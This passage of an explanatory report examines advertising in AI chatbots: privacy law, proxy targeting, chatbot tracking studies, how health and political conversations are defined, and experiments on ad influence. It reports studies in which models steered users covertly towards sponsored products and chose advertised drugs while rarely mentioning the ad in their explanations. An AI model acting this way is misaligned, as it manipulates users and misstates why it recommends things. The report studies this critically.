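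The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has filled part of the gap case by case. In February 2023 it alleged that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had promised to keep health information from advertisers and then shared it with Facebook, Google and others. GoodRx had also compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including heart and blood pressure medicines, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them ads related to their health. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, and the order bars it from sharing users' health data with outside companies for advertising.

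A month later the FTC announced a similar case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, which agreed to pay $7.8 million. BetterHelp had uploaded customers' email addresses to Facebook to show ads to them and to similar people. Everyone on the list had sought therapy, so the list revealed something about their mental health even though the addresses contained no medical information, much as the spouse's name revealed sensitive information in the Lithuanian case.

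The two orders bind only GoodRx and BetterHelp, but other companies can infer from them what the FTC will pursue. Both cases depended partly on broken promises, and the same reasoning could apply to a placement rule. If a company tells users that no ads appear near conversations about health and then shows them there, the statement may be deceptive even if the ads used no health data. A company can reduce this risk by improving its classifier or, more easily, by weakening the promise.

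Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, applies whether or not a company has promised to protect health data. It covers information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, expressly including health information that an algorithm infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect or process such data beyond what it needs to provide the service the person requested, separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Individuals can sue over violations. If a man in Spokane asks an assistant about chest pain, the operator may process his message to answer it. The operator would probably need his consent to use the same message to choose an insurer's ad, because it doesn't need to choose an ad to answer his question.

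The Washington act does not cover politics, and most US state privacy laws do not count political opinions as sensitive data. An American who tells an assistant why she has left her party therefore has much less legal protection than one who describes a rash. EU law protects both kinds of information equally, and a separate EU law on political advertising also restricts profiling.

### Whether these laws keep ads out of a conversation

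Suppose an operator decides in the morning to show everyone the same mattress ad that day, and the ad later appears below the woman's message about her numb hand. This breaks a placement rule like OpenAI's, but the operator used nothing she wrote to choose the ad, so the European and Washington laws would not normally prohibit it. Those laws could prohibit an insurer's ad that the system chose because of her hand.

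| Rule | Same ad for everyone, beside symptoms | Ad chosen because of the symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Allowed | Needs explicit consent |
| DSA, Article 26(3), if it applies | Allowed | Forbidden if the choice involves profiling |
| My Health My Data Act | Allowed | Needs consent |
| OpenAI's placement rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The laws concern the use of sensitive information far more than the placement of ads, but the two are hard to separate in an AI assistant. Operators rarely show everyone the same ad, since advertisers pay for ads that match the conversation. The laws therefore apply to many of the ads that a placement rule would also block. However, a user can consent to the use of her health data under these laws, whereas OpenAI's placement rule protects her even if she has agreed to personalised ads.

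Utah has come closest to a placement rule. Its HB 452 bars a mental health chatbot from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself, according to The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026). The law restricts how the conversation is used, not where ads appear, so a clearly labelled ad that took no account of the conversation might still be allowed. Read literally, the law would also prevent a classifier from reading a chat and clearing it for ads, so the easiest way to comply is to show none. But the law covers chatbots that offer therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it, and it is not clear that this includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Gross and van Kolfschooten estimate that around 10 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users seek emotional support there.

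Strict data laws also create a problem for operators of exclusion zones. Keeping ads away from people who are ill requires a classifier to infer who is ill, and the European Court reads Article 9 as applying regardless of the company's purpose. An operator can limit the intrusion by using the classifier's result only to block the ad and then deleting the result. Storing a "sensitive" label with the user's account creates a new piece of health data.

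### Older rules at Google and Meta

Google and Meta limited the use of sensitive information in advertising long before AI assistants carried ads. Google's policy on personalised ads bars advertisers from targeting people based on health conditions, financial difficulty, relationship trouble, religion, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects. For example, a clinic may not compile a list of people who visited its page on depression and then show them ads on other websites.

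The policy applies to personalisation, but search ads depend mostly on the query, so the same clinic can generally buy an ad beside a search for depression treatment, subject to Google's separate rules for health advertisers. This distinction was reasonable for search, where queries are a few words long and people often want a business to respond. It works poorly for an assistant, where the query may be a page about the user's marriage.

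Meta used to let advertisers target people by thousands of interests inferred from what they did on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2022 it began to remove options that people might consider sensitive, including "Lung cancer awareness", "World Diabetes Day", "LGBT culture" and "Catholic Church". Meta said these interests reflected what people had interacted with, not who they were. But a woman might follow a page about lung cancer because her father has it, and an advertiser could still use that interest to reach patients' families.

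Advertisers could still reach the same audiences without the deleted options. Later in 2022 the news site The Markup reported that many interests close to the deleted ones were still available. Till Speicher and colleagues had already shown in a 2018 paper, *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, that an advertiser on Facebook could reach or exclude a group without using any sensitive option. It could choose ordinary interests that are common in the group or upload a list of people from public records. It could also ask Facebook to find more people who resembled those on the list. Interests used this way are proxies, permitted signals that stand in for forbidden ones. For example, an advertiser that cannot select diabetes can look for people interested in sugar-free baking and foot care.

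The advertiser does not need to know which proxies work. If it asks Meta to find people likely to buy glucose monitors, the ad delivery system can learn from earlier buyers which signals predict a purchase, and many of those signals will be related to diabetes. The same problem is well known from fair-housing and other civil-rights cases about ads for homes and jobs.

### How a chat can affect later ads

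On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to target ads. For example, Meta says someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Users can opt out only by not talking to the assistant. Meta says it does not target ads using conversations about health, political views, sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership.

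Meta's full list of excluded topics follows Article 9 of the GDPR quite closely, so it has the same gaps. Article 9 does not mention debt, grief, loneliness, divorce or homelessness. OpenAI includes all of these in some form in its list of sensitive user contexts. A man who tells Meta AI that his wife has died and that he doesn't know how to cook for one has not clearly raised an excluded topic, and Meta could show him ads for ready meals the next week without breaking its promise.

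Here too, an interest that seems harmless can be a proxy for sensitive information. Suppose a user asks Meta AI for gentle hikes and mentions that she had a hip replacement in March. If Meta drops the sentence about her hip and keeps the interest in gentle hikes, it has followed its rule, but that interest still reflects the operation. Discarding the entire conversation would be safer, but Meta then couldn't use it to show her hiking ads.

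A company can also pass information from a chat to others, even when no ad appears in the chat. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues measured this on the websites of 20 popular chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* (2026). They created a new account on each site, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded the traffic the browser sent while the chatbot answered. They searched this traffic for the prompt, words from it, the address of the chat, and the account's name and email, including in encoded or scrambled form.

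Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one outside company. Twelve sites contacted advertising companies, including SeaArt, which contacted 13 advertisers in a single session. Fifteen sites sent out the web address or identifier of the conversation. An address lets the recipient recognise the same conversation again. It does not contain the text of the chat, but the recipient may be able to read the chat if it is open to anyone with the link.

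The sites Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which records visitors' screens so that site owners can see how people use a page. Clarity also received the account's name and email because they were on the same screen. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to draw a map of nearby shops. The Chinese chatbot Kimi put the prompt in the page title, where Google's advertising tags collected it.

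Much of this looks like carelessness. Common web tools collect page titles and addresses by default, which does little harm on a shop's website but much more when the title is a question about pregnancy. This can happen even on a service without ads. Claude has none, but it put a keyword from the prompt in the page title, and a customer support tool on the page collected it. This sends health information to another company, though it is very different from using that information to target an ad.

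Jazlan and colleagues could see what data left the browser but not what the recipients did with it or what the chatbot companies later passed on from their own servers. They also tested only one prompt in one browser, Chrome, which does not block trackers as Safari and Firefox do. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, but this is weak reassurance because Google and Meta are the largest sellers of online ads and can move data from their assistants to their ad systems without it leaving the company.

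In the private modes that some chatbots offered, no outside company received any part of the conversation or the user's identity. The privacy notices for these modes mostly cover storage and training, so users would not learn from them that the modes also reduce tracking. ChatGPT's Temporary Chats are one such mode and carry no ads.

DeepAI, a smaller chatbot and image generator, keeps ads out of few sensitive conversations, if any. In March 2026 a reporter for The Capitol Forum, an investigative news service, gave it 52 prompts, each time claiming to be 12 years old and mentioning a subject such as health, religion, sexual orientation or immigration status. Ads appeared under 45 of the answers. When the reporter posed as a 12-year-old boy and asked about treatment for depression, DeepAI showed an ad for a $39.99 meditation course whose teacher claimed to have been a healer since the time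 of the lost continent of Lemuria.

No ads appeared when the reporter claimed to be a Democrat, a Republican or a leukaemia patient. The test cannot show whether a filter caught those prompts or the system had no suitable product to advertise. It is also unclear who placed the ads that did appear. Several featured Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, but Amazon called them unauthorised. Two ad networks that work with chatbots, Koah and Thrad, did not serve the ads, according to Koah and DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona.

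Baragona told The Capitol Forum that the system writes the ads almost instantly from the user's prompt and the product being advertised, and that it does not share the user's messages with the brand. He did not believe the ads violated privacy law, but that may depend largely on whether they count as contextual. The federal law on children's data, COPPA, requires a parent's consent before a site knowingly collects a young child's personal information, but makes an exception for identifiers used in contextual advertising. Haley Hinkle of the children's group Fairplay argued that DeepAI's ads do not qualify for this exception because they grow "directly out of specific data inputs from the child". Her argument is strong on common-sense grounds, since the only context on the page was what the child had typed, but it is less certain legally because DeepAI could answer that it had matched an ad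 to a page, as the exception allows.

Baragona's assurance about messages resembles OpenAI's promise that advertisers never see a user's chats. Even if both are true, an advertiser could still get a good idea of what someone was discussing. Suppose a mattress maker runs two groups of ads in an assistant, one for people comparing prices and one for people who wake up with back pain, and gives each group its own web link. To use invented figures, suppose also that 10% of its customers overall have chronic back pain, compared with 60% of those who arrive through the second link. The mattress maker could then infer that a visitor who used that link probably has back pain, without seeing any of her messages.

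If she buys a mattress, the maker can link this information to her name and address. It can then upload her email address to a social network to find her again, much as GoodRx did with customers who bought heart medicine. Even if she buys nothing, the landing page may recognise her browser. Iesha White of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads told The Capitol Forum that such pages collect information on people who click, so that the brand can tell which ads work.

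An advertiser can infer only the probable topic of a conversation from a click on its ad, because the assistant may match the ad to conversations that the advertiser did not have in mind. Narrower ads, such as the many variations that OpenAI recommends, make the inference more reliable. If the placement classifier misses a sensitive conversation, the harm can last after the user closes the chat, because the advertiser may keep a record of which ad she clicked.

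### How auditors have checked the European ban

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues studied four audit reports from the first round, published in late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They compared how auditors from the accounting firms EY and KPMG had checked compliance with several duties, including the Article 26(3) ban on using sensitive data to target ads.

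For YouTube, EY relied on an allow list, a fixed menu of targeting options that excludes sensitive ones. For Facebook and Instagram, EY noted that contracts made another party, the "data controller", responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign. For TikTok, KPMG tested whether the system blocked ads that used forbidden keywords.

Each check examines what an advertiser can openly request. An allow list that omits "diabetes" may still include sugar-free baking, and a keyword filter that blocks "depression" will still allow an ad aimed at people who watch sad videos at four in the morning. Neither check covers ad delivery, where the platform's own model can use behaviour to predict who should see an ad for glucose monitors. Solarova and colleagues write that the auditors verified explicit rules and not "functional outcomes". The contract is even weaker evidence, because it establishes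 who is to blame if sensitive data is used but doesn't show whether anyone used it.

Keyword lists stop the crudest abuses, and a regulator would have an easy case against a platform that failed even this test. But a platform could pass and still do almost any amount of targeting by proxy. The audits also examine a system at one moment, but ad models keep changing as they are trained on new data.

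The auditors' conclusions are also hard to compare. Across the duties that Solarova and colleagues examined, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A positive conclusion may partly reflect an auditor's willingness to accept thin evidence. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

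One recommended way to check whether an assistant uses sensitive information to choose ads is to audit its behaviour. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run simulated accounts and record what the platform shows them. For example, one account could describe a numb hand on Tuesday while an otherwise identical account asks about a broken lamp. On Thursday, both would ask for a packing list for Lisbon. If the first account saw more ads for health insurance, over enough repetitions to rule out chance, the earlier chat had probably affected the choice of ads, whatever options the advertiser had selected.

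A platform's own explanation of why an ad appeared can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

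## Where a health conversation begins

A rule that keeps ads out of health conversations has to define them. An operator could exclude every conversation about health, every request for medical advice, or every conversation that discloses a particular person's condition. OpenAI has come close to each of these in turn. Its launch promise covered health as a subject, its policy until April kept ads out of medical advice conversations by default, and its present policy depends mostly on disclosure.

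### Three definitions

A rule covering any health subject is the easiest to explain. It protects someone who asks how long chemotherapy lasts without saying why, and the classifier only has to recognise the topic. But it covers a great many conversations. HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reproduces a medical journal's editorial, which cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. That is over a quarter of the 800 million weekly users usually quoted for ChatGPT. Many of those seeking advice presumably want a running plan or a recipe with more fibre. The rule also misses illness that comes up in conversations about something else, such as when a man asks for help with an email telling his manager he will be away for radiotherapy.

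A rule covering requests for medical advice protects people who are about to act on the answer, including healthy ones. This fits the University of Sydney's concern that ads gain influence from the trust people place in a chatbot's guidance. However, the rule doesn't cover people in distress who don't ask for advice, such as a woman who writes that her biopsy came back positive and that she hasn't told anyone yet. The word "medical" is also hard to apply, since advice on sleep, food or exercise can be medical for one person and ordinary for another.

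A rule that removes ads only when someone discloses a health condition still allows them beside general health questions. This rule costs the operator the least, but whether it protects people depends on how they phrase their questions. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the privacy risks in return for useful answers, but they were more guarded about abortion and, in some cases, sexually transmitted infections. Few protected themselves except by disclosing less or deleting data. A careful user might type "how long does chlamydia take to show up" without mentioning herself, and the rule would then allow ads in her conversation.

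The narrowest version of such a rule would cover only people in a mental health crisis. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have mental health-related conversations. OpenAI was looking for psychosis, mania, suicide risk and emotional reliance, so the estimate leaves out physical illness and ordinary grief, which OpenAI's ad policy also covers. The health exclusion therefore probably covers many more people than this estimate, but far fewer than 230 million a week.

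### Eight invented conversations

The conversations in this table are invented. The last column is a prediction based on OpenAI's three tests of subject, centrality and disclosure.

| Invented conversation | Any health subject | Request for medical advice | Disclosed condition | OpenAI's tests, probably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man wants a firm mattress because his back aches in the mornings | Unclear | Ads | No ads | Ads |
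| A woman asks which shoes to buy for her first runs after knee surgery | Unclear | Unclear | No ads | Ads |
| A user asks which supplements help with constant tiredness | No ads | No ads | Unclear | Ads |
| A student asks for a very strict diet and mentions weighing herself all day | No ads | Unclear | Ads | No ads |
| A user asks which pregnancy test works earliest | No ads | Unclear | Ads | Ads |
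| A man asks how to wash his mother, who has dementia, without frightening her | No ads | No ads | No ads | No ads |
| A sociology student wants an outline for an essay on depression | No ads | Ads | Ads | Ads |
| A widow plans, alone, the trip that she and her husband had booked | Ads | Ads | Ads | No ads |

The man washing his mother is the only case with the same result in every column. OpenAI's policy covers a family member's sensitive health condition, and dementia is clearly one. If a paid carer asked the same question about a client, careful readers could disagree about whether to allow ads. The client's dementia, like a colleague's cancer, could be covered only as personal vulnerability. A reader who followed the policy's wording would exclude ads, while another might compare the carer to a doctor looking something up at work and allow ads.

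If a man with an aching back is shopping for a mattress, a mattress ad is hardly an intrusion. A stricter reader could object that his pain is more than a passing reference, because it is his whole reason for buying. If he added that he hadn't slept properly for a month and that his tablets had stopped working, most readers would probably exclude ads.

Knee surgery is harder to dismiss as a health topic than an ache. When a runner mentions it while shopping for shoes, readers could disagree about whether she is just shopping or is a patient who wants to know if she has healed. ChatGPT's reply could settle the matter. If it lists four pairs of shoes, the conversation is still about shopping, but if it tells her to check with her surgeon before running, half the text is now medical. OpenAI doesn't say in its policy how much the assistant's replies count in deciding whether a conversation is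 about health.

With supplements, the disagreement is about the word "constant". Tiredness can come from short nights, but also from anaemia, depression or cancer. OpenAI may approve American advertisers of dietary supplements, and it may treat supplements widely sold through major retailers as ordinary wellness products if the ads make no medical claims. A supplement ad would therefore match this conversation very well, but it could also persuade someone who needs a blood test to try vitamins for two months first.

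None of the three definitions covers the widow, because grief is not an illness and she is asking about hotels. OpenAI's policy does cover her, since it lists grief as a form of personal vulnerability. But she might mention her husband's death only once in a conversation about travel. A reader who gives more weight to what she disclosed would exclude ads, while one who gives more weight to the main subject might allow them, reasoning that he died two years ago and that she would be glad of a cheaper room.

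### Four sources of blur

People often express distress without clinical words. The student who wants a strict diet has named no illness and may not think she has one, so a rule that applies only to disclosed conditions would not cover her. OpenAI's policy can cover her because it also applies to significant mental distress, which a reader could infer from her constant weighing. If she didn't mention the weighing, her message would look like the general diet queries that OpenAI's spokesperson gave as an example of conversations suitable for ads. The advertiser rules would then give her some protection, because they exclude diet pills, detox programmes and health coaching. But they may still allow ads for workout programmes and fitness equipment, which could be a worryingly close match for her request.

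A purchase can also reveal a condition. Someone who asks which pregnancy test works earliest hasn't explicitly disclosed anything, but few people ask this out of curiosity. OpenAI's tests would probably allow an ad. One careful reader would call the question a product comparison, while another would say it reveals a possible pregnancy, which the user may be hoping for or dreading. Questions about stoma bags, nicotine patches and wigs for people losing their hair raise the same problem. Details that reveal little separately can also reveal more together. Kaleva and colleagues point out that talk of menstrual cycles and patterns of symptoms can show that someone is pregnant. A rule that excluded every revealing purchase would need a list of products that could never be complete.

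Some conversations become sensitive late. A sociology student asks for help with an essay outline, and an ad beside it would probably be acceptable. Nine messages later, the student writes that the essay is due tomorrow and that getting out of bed has been impossible since Sunday. A classifier can keep ads out from then on, but the student has already seen one under the second reply. Readers could also disagree about whether ads should return if the next message is about footnotes. OpenAI's policy refers to conversations, not messages, which suggests that the exclusion should last, but the wording isn't explicit.

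OpenAI has acknowledged a similar difficulty in its safety work, writing that signs of risk can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". It has tested what it calls safety summaries, but these focus on self-harm and harm to others, so they may not help with a diagnosis or a divorce that emerges slowly. An earlier OpenAI post listed long conversations among the places where its safeguards needed strengthening. Both posts are about how ChatGPT answers, but a classifier that decides where to place ads has to read the same long chats.

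The assistant's memory adds facts that are not in the current conversation. Suppose a user told ChatGPT in March that he had stopped drinking after a hospital stay, and in November he asks for a good restaurant for his birthday. A classifier that reads only the November chat finds nothing sensitive. If it also reads the saved memory, its designers have to decide how long a disclosure should count. If it counted forever, he would see no ads even when he asked about garden hoses, and the system would have to keep treating him as a former patient.

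ChatGPT can also be the first to bring up a user's health. If it remembers the hospital stay and recommends places with good alcohol-free drinks, it refers to his condition without being asked about it. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) describes a hypothetical commercial version, in which ChatGPT remembers a user's favourite soft drink and recommends it during a conversation about mental wellness.

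Users can limit what the assistant brings up, but the controls are easy to misunderstand. According to OpenAI, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. OpenAI also promises not to target ads using data synced from connected health accounts, such as a blood test result, but only the ordinary ad rules cover the same result if a user types it into a chat.

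### How often people agree

OpenAI's policy does not give figures for how often its reviewers agree on cases like these, but research on related tasks gives some idea. These studies usually report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

When sensitive conversations are rare, the raw percentage of chats on which reviewers agree can make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 chats as sensitive, and 6 of these are the same chats. They agree on 92 chats, including 86 that both call ordinary, but disagree on 8 of the 14 that at least one of them marked as sensitive. Two people marking 10 chats each at random would agree on about 82. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement, here 10 divided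 by 18, or about 0.56.

For *Dreaddit* (2019), a collection of Reddit posts, Elsbeth Turcan and Kathleen McKeown asked crowd workers whether the writers of short passages were stressed. The workers were unanimous on 39% of the passages, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate. The passages came from forums on subjects such as anxiety, abuse and money trouble, where people tend to describe their problems openly. Agreement could well be lower on a remark in the middle of a chat about mattresses.

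Training seems to help people rate risk consistently. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018), Han-Chin Shing and colleagues had experts and crowd workers rate the suicide risk of Reddit users on a four-level scale. Agreement was 0.81 among the experts and 0.55 among the crowd workers, on a measure similar to kappa. An operator could therefore expect more consistent labels from clinicians, at least for severe cases.

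Even clinicians disagree when the question calls for more judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, who agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and they are only indirect evidence about ads because they concern the quality of replies.

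All three figures concern mental health. People should agree more easily on whether someone has disclosed a physical illness, because "I have diabetes" is a plain statement of fact. They may still disagree about whether the condition is sensitive enough to count.

### Which conversations suit a hospital ad

WebMD Ignite, which runs marketing for healthcare organisations, announced in November 2026 that it would help American health systems advertise on ChatGPT, through an offer it developed with OpenAI. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company has already started a cardiology campaign with an academic medical centre, and that its campaigns test different wordings, locations and "eligible conversational contexts". OpenAI alone decides which health systems may advertise, which ads to approve and where they appear.

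The commercial interest is easy to understand. Pennic cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. If sensitive conversations are closed to ads, though, it is not obvious which ones could still carry a cardiology ad.

Some general questions seem suitable for ads, such as what a cardiologist does or what the two numbers in a blood pressure reading mean. The present policy allows ads here, and one from a local hospital would probably do little harm.

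Questions that compare hospitals are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks which of three hospitals in Cleveland has the best results for heart valve surgery. Almost everyone who asks this has a faulty valve or a relative with one. But the question doesn't mention anyone's condition, so OpenAI's tests might allow an ad. If the user adds "for my dad", the policy should exclude the ad, even though the family's situation is the same.

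This is also where an ad could most influence a decision. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Advertising and large language models* that language models already shape how patients choose clinicians and treatments, and that advertising through these models may affect those choices. Medical journals have an older rule for a similar problem. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises against selling ads "intended to be juxtaposed with editorial content on the same product". EBSCO quotes this rule in a blog post criticising ad-funded reference tools for doctors, but it sells its own reference tools by subscription and so has an interest in the argument.

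If the journal editors' rule applied to ChatGPT, a heart centre could advertise beside an explanation of blood pressure but not beside an answer that compares heart centres. This seems a better test for hospital ads than disclosure alone, because it also protects the user who leaves out "for my dad". But the ad auction rewards relevance, so it favours the conversations that the rule would exclude.

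Even when a user has chest pain and may urgently need a hospital, a hospital ad could only distract from the answer. ChatGPT can tell the user to call an ambulance without an ad, and the hospital that wins the ad auction may not be the nearest one with an emergency department.

OpenAI does not allow ads for invasive or high-risk procedures, so an approved medical centre could probably advertise a heart screening but not a heart valve operation.

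### When the model reads the ad

In all these cases the ad appears below the answer, and the worry is how it affects the user. An ad can also affect the answer if it is part of the model's input. A team led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, tested this with drug ads and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, each model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient, after seeing either the case alone or a real drug ad followed by the case. The ad was clearly labelled as an ad, and it described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the choices came from the ad.

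*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. The study covered 258,559 responses. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

The average combines very different results across companies. According to Jeannot, the effect was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect. The test used versions available in February 2026, so the ranking may not hold for newer models, but the results suggest that susceptibility to ads is not inevitable.

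The ads mostly changed the models' choice among treatments that were all reasonable. They did not clearly make the models recommend unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. That limits the medical harm but makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor checking the answer against guidelines would find nothing wrong. When the models explained their choices in free text, they mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of responses. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other responses.

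OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's ads separate from its answers, but in the experiment the ad was part of the prompt, so the rise from 35% to 47.6% does not measure what happens when ChatGPT shows an ad under its reply. The researchers also measured only the models' choices, not whether a patient who reads an unbiased answer and then sees a drug ad below it would ask for that drug. For now, ChatGPT would not show ads for prescription drugs, because OpenAI does not list them among the health products it may approve.

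One of Erickson's invented examples shows a banner for Serta mattresses under ChatGPT's advice to a user with symptoms of depression. In others, ChatGPT recommends a branded antidepressant or vodka within the advice itself. Erickson regards the banner as mostly an annoyance and the ads inside the answers as the real danger, because users may not recognise them as ads. OpenAI's placement rule is stricter about the banner, and should exclude it if the user's distress is significant.

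Experiments on shopping support Erickson's concern about ads inside answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two randomised studies of 2,012 people, with conditions ranging from ordinary sponsored search results to an AI that covertly promoted products. The AI was highly effective at steering people towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing, and labels like those on shopping sites did not seem enough to reveal the steering. The studies used consumer products, so the size of the effect may differ for medicines.

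Users may be able to counter some of this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding an instruction of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Jeannot similarly advises doctors with drug questions to ask the model for the alternatives and its reasons for preferring one.

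An ad shown separately from the answer can still reach the model if a user copies it into the chat and asks whether the product is any good. The model then reads the ad just before answering, much as in the Mount Sinai experiment, even though the operator has kept its two systems separate.

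## Where a political conversation begins

The political content entry in OpenAI's policy excludes "political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning, or mobilization related to elections, candidates, or public policy", so a conversation about politics can carry ads if it contains none of these.

Two other entries on the brand unsafe list depend instead on the subject of the conversation, whatever the user wants from it. One covers conversations "focused on contentious social, cultural, or identity issues", and the other covers those centred on disasters, crises, armed conflicts, terrorism or mass-casualty incidents. The entry on conflicts has no time limit, so taken literally it would also keep ads away from a pupil revising the Battle of Hastings.

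### Subject and purpose

Each row of this table pairs a question with a request on the same subject. The conversations are invented, and the results are predictions based on OpenAI's wording.

| Subject | Question | Result | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter registration | How do I register in Ohio? | Ads | Write a text urging my neighbours to register | No ads |
| A tax rule | Can I deduct my home office? | Ads | Draft a letter asking my senator to abolish the deduction | No ads |
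| A candidate's record | How did she vote on housing? | Ads | Turn her housing votes into a leaflet against her | No ads |
| Abortion access | How do state abortion laws differ? | No ads | Write a speech for a rally about abortion | No ads |
| A newspaper subscription | Which paper is cheapest online? | Ads | Help me persuade my union branch to cancel its paper for endorsing the mayor | No ads |

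Abortion is the only subject here contentious enough to exclude ads whatever the purpose of the conversation. If a woman who needs an abortion asks for the nearest clinic, the health entry probably excludes ads too.

Users' purpose is plain when they ask ChatGPT to write something, but often unclear when they ask a question. An undecided voter and a volunteer about to knock on doors can both ask how a candidate voted on housing, and the classifier can't tell them apart until the volunteer asks for talking points. A user who asks which candidate would be better for renters is not trying to persuade anyone, but ChatGPT's answer may well persuade her, and OpenAI does not say whether that counts.

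Complaints are hard to classify too. A user might ask about the home office deduction, then write three angry paragraphs about how unfair the tax system is before drafting the letter to the senator. Reviewers would disagree about whether those paragraphs are advocacy or grumbling.

The narrow wording also leaves out political opinions. A woman who tells ChatGPT why she has lost faith in her party is not campaigning, so an ad may appear beneath the reply. Google's targeting policy, *Political content in personalized ads*, lists political opinions, ideologies and "engagement in political discourse" as sensitive, whether or not the person wants to change anyone's mind. A placement rule with the same list would keep ads out of her conversation, and out of one where a user asks for a newspaper that isn't hostile to his party.

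OpenAI defines politics more broadly for advertisers. It refuses ads that take a side on public policy or contested social issues, ads that encourage people to vote, and all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements. An election office in Ohio therefore cannot advertise the registration deadline beneath a question about registering, though a mattress maker can advertise there. The definition for users is narrower. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which explains what people may not do with ChatGPT, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. One letter to a senator about a tax deduction is not campaigning by that definition, but it is advocacy under the placement rule.

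### How people label political ads

Social media platforms have years of experience separating political ads from other ads. Conversations are harder to classify in most respects, because they can change direction at any message and usually come from a private person, while an ad is short and finished, and the platform can check who paid for it. Ads are harder in one respect, because some political advertisers disguise what they are doing, which a person chatting with an assistant rarely has a reason to do.

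A platform also needs people to agree on which ads are political before it can train a classifier to find them. Sosnovik and Goga (2021), in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, studied 54,600 Facebook ads that American volunteers had collected with a browser extension from the news organisation ProPublica. At least three volunteers had voted on whether each ad was political, without instructions on what the word meant. They were unanimous on only about half of them.

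The sample exaggerates the disagreement. ProPublica shared only ads that the advertiser had declared political or that at least one volunteer had marked as political, so it left out most of the ads that everyone would agree are not political, such as those for shoes and mattresses. The volunteers had also chosen to join a project on political advertising, and they could see the "Paid for by" label on declared ads.

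Volunteers mostly agreed about ads that mentioned politicians or elections, and they unanimously judged 85% of ads from political actors and public figures to be political. They disagreed most about ads on social issues. All the volunteers called an ad political when a charity supporting the UN refugee agency asked whether America should "turn away from this child", but only a third said the same of the charity's appeal for food and medicine for Syrians. A majority of volunteers agreed with advertisers on only 83% of the ads that the advertisers had declared political.

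Sosnovik and Goga then trained four classifiers on different sets of these labels. All four used Naive Bayes, a simple method that classifies a text by how often words occur in it. One was trained only on ads that every volunteer had called political. In a fresh sample, it flagged 97% of such ads, but only 67% of the ads that a minority of volunteers had called political. Another, trained on ads that a majority had called political, flagged 98% of the first group and 89% of the second. The two classifiers differed mainly on the ads that had divided the volunteers, so the choice of labels largely determined which of those ads were flagged as political.

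Language models are far better than Naive Bayes at interpreting text. Petter Törnberg reported in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers at Annotating Political Social Media Messages* (2024) that GPT-4 could identify a politician's party from a single tweet more accurately than human experts in all eleven countries tested. This suggests that a modern classifier need not be weak outside English. But even a better model would have to learn one group's opinion of whether an appeal for Syrian refugees is political, because no record settles that question as it does a politician's party.

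### Facebook's undeclared political ads

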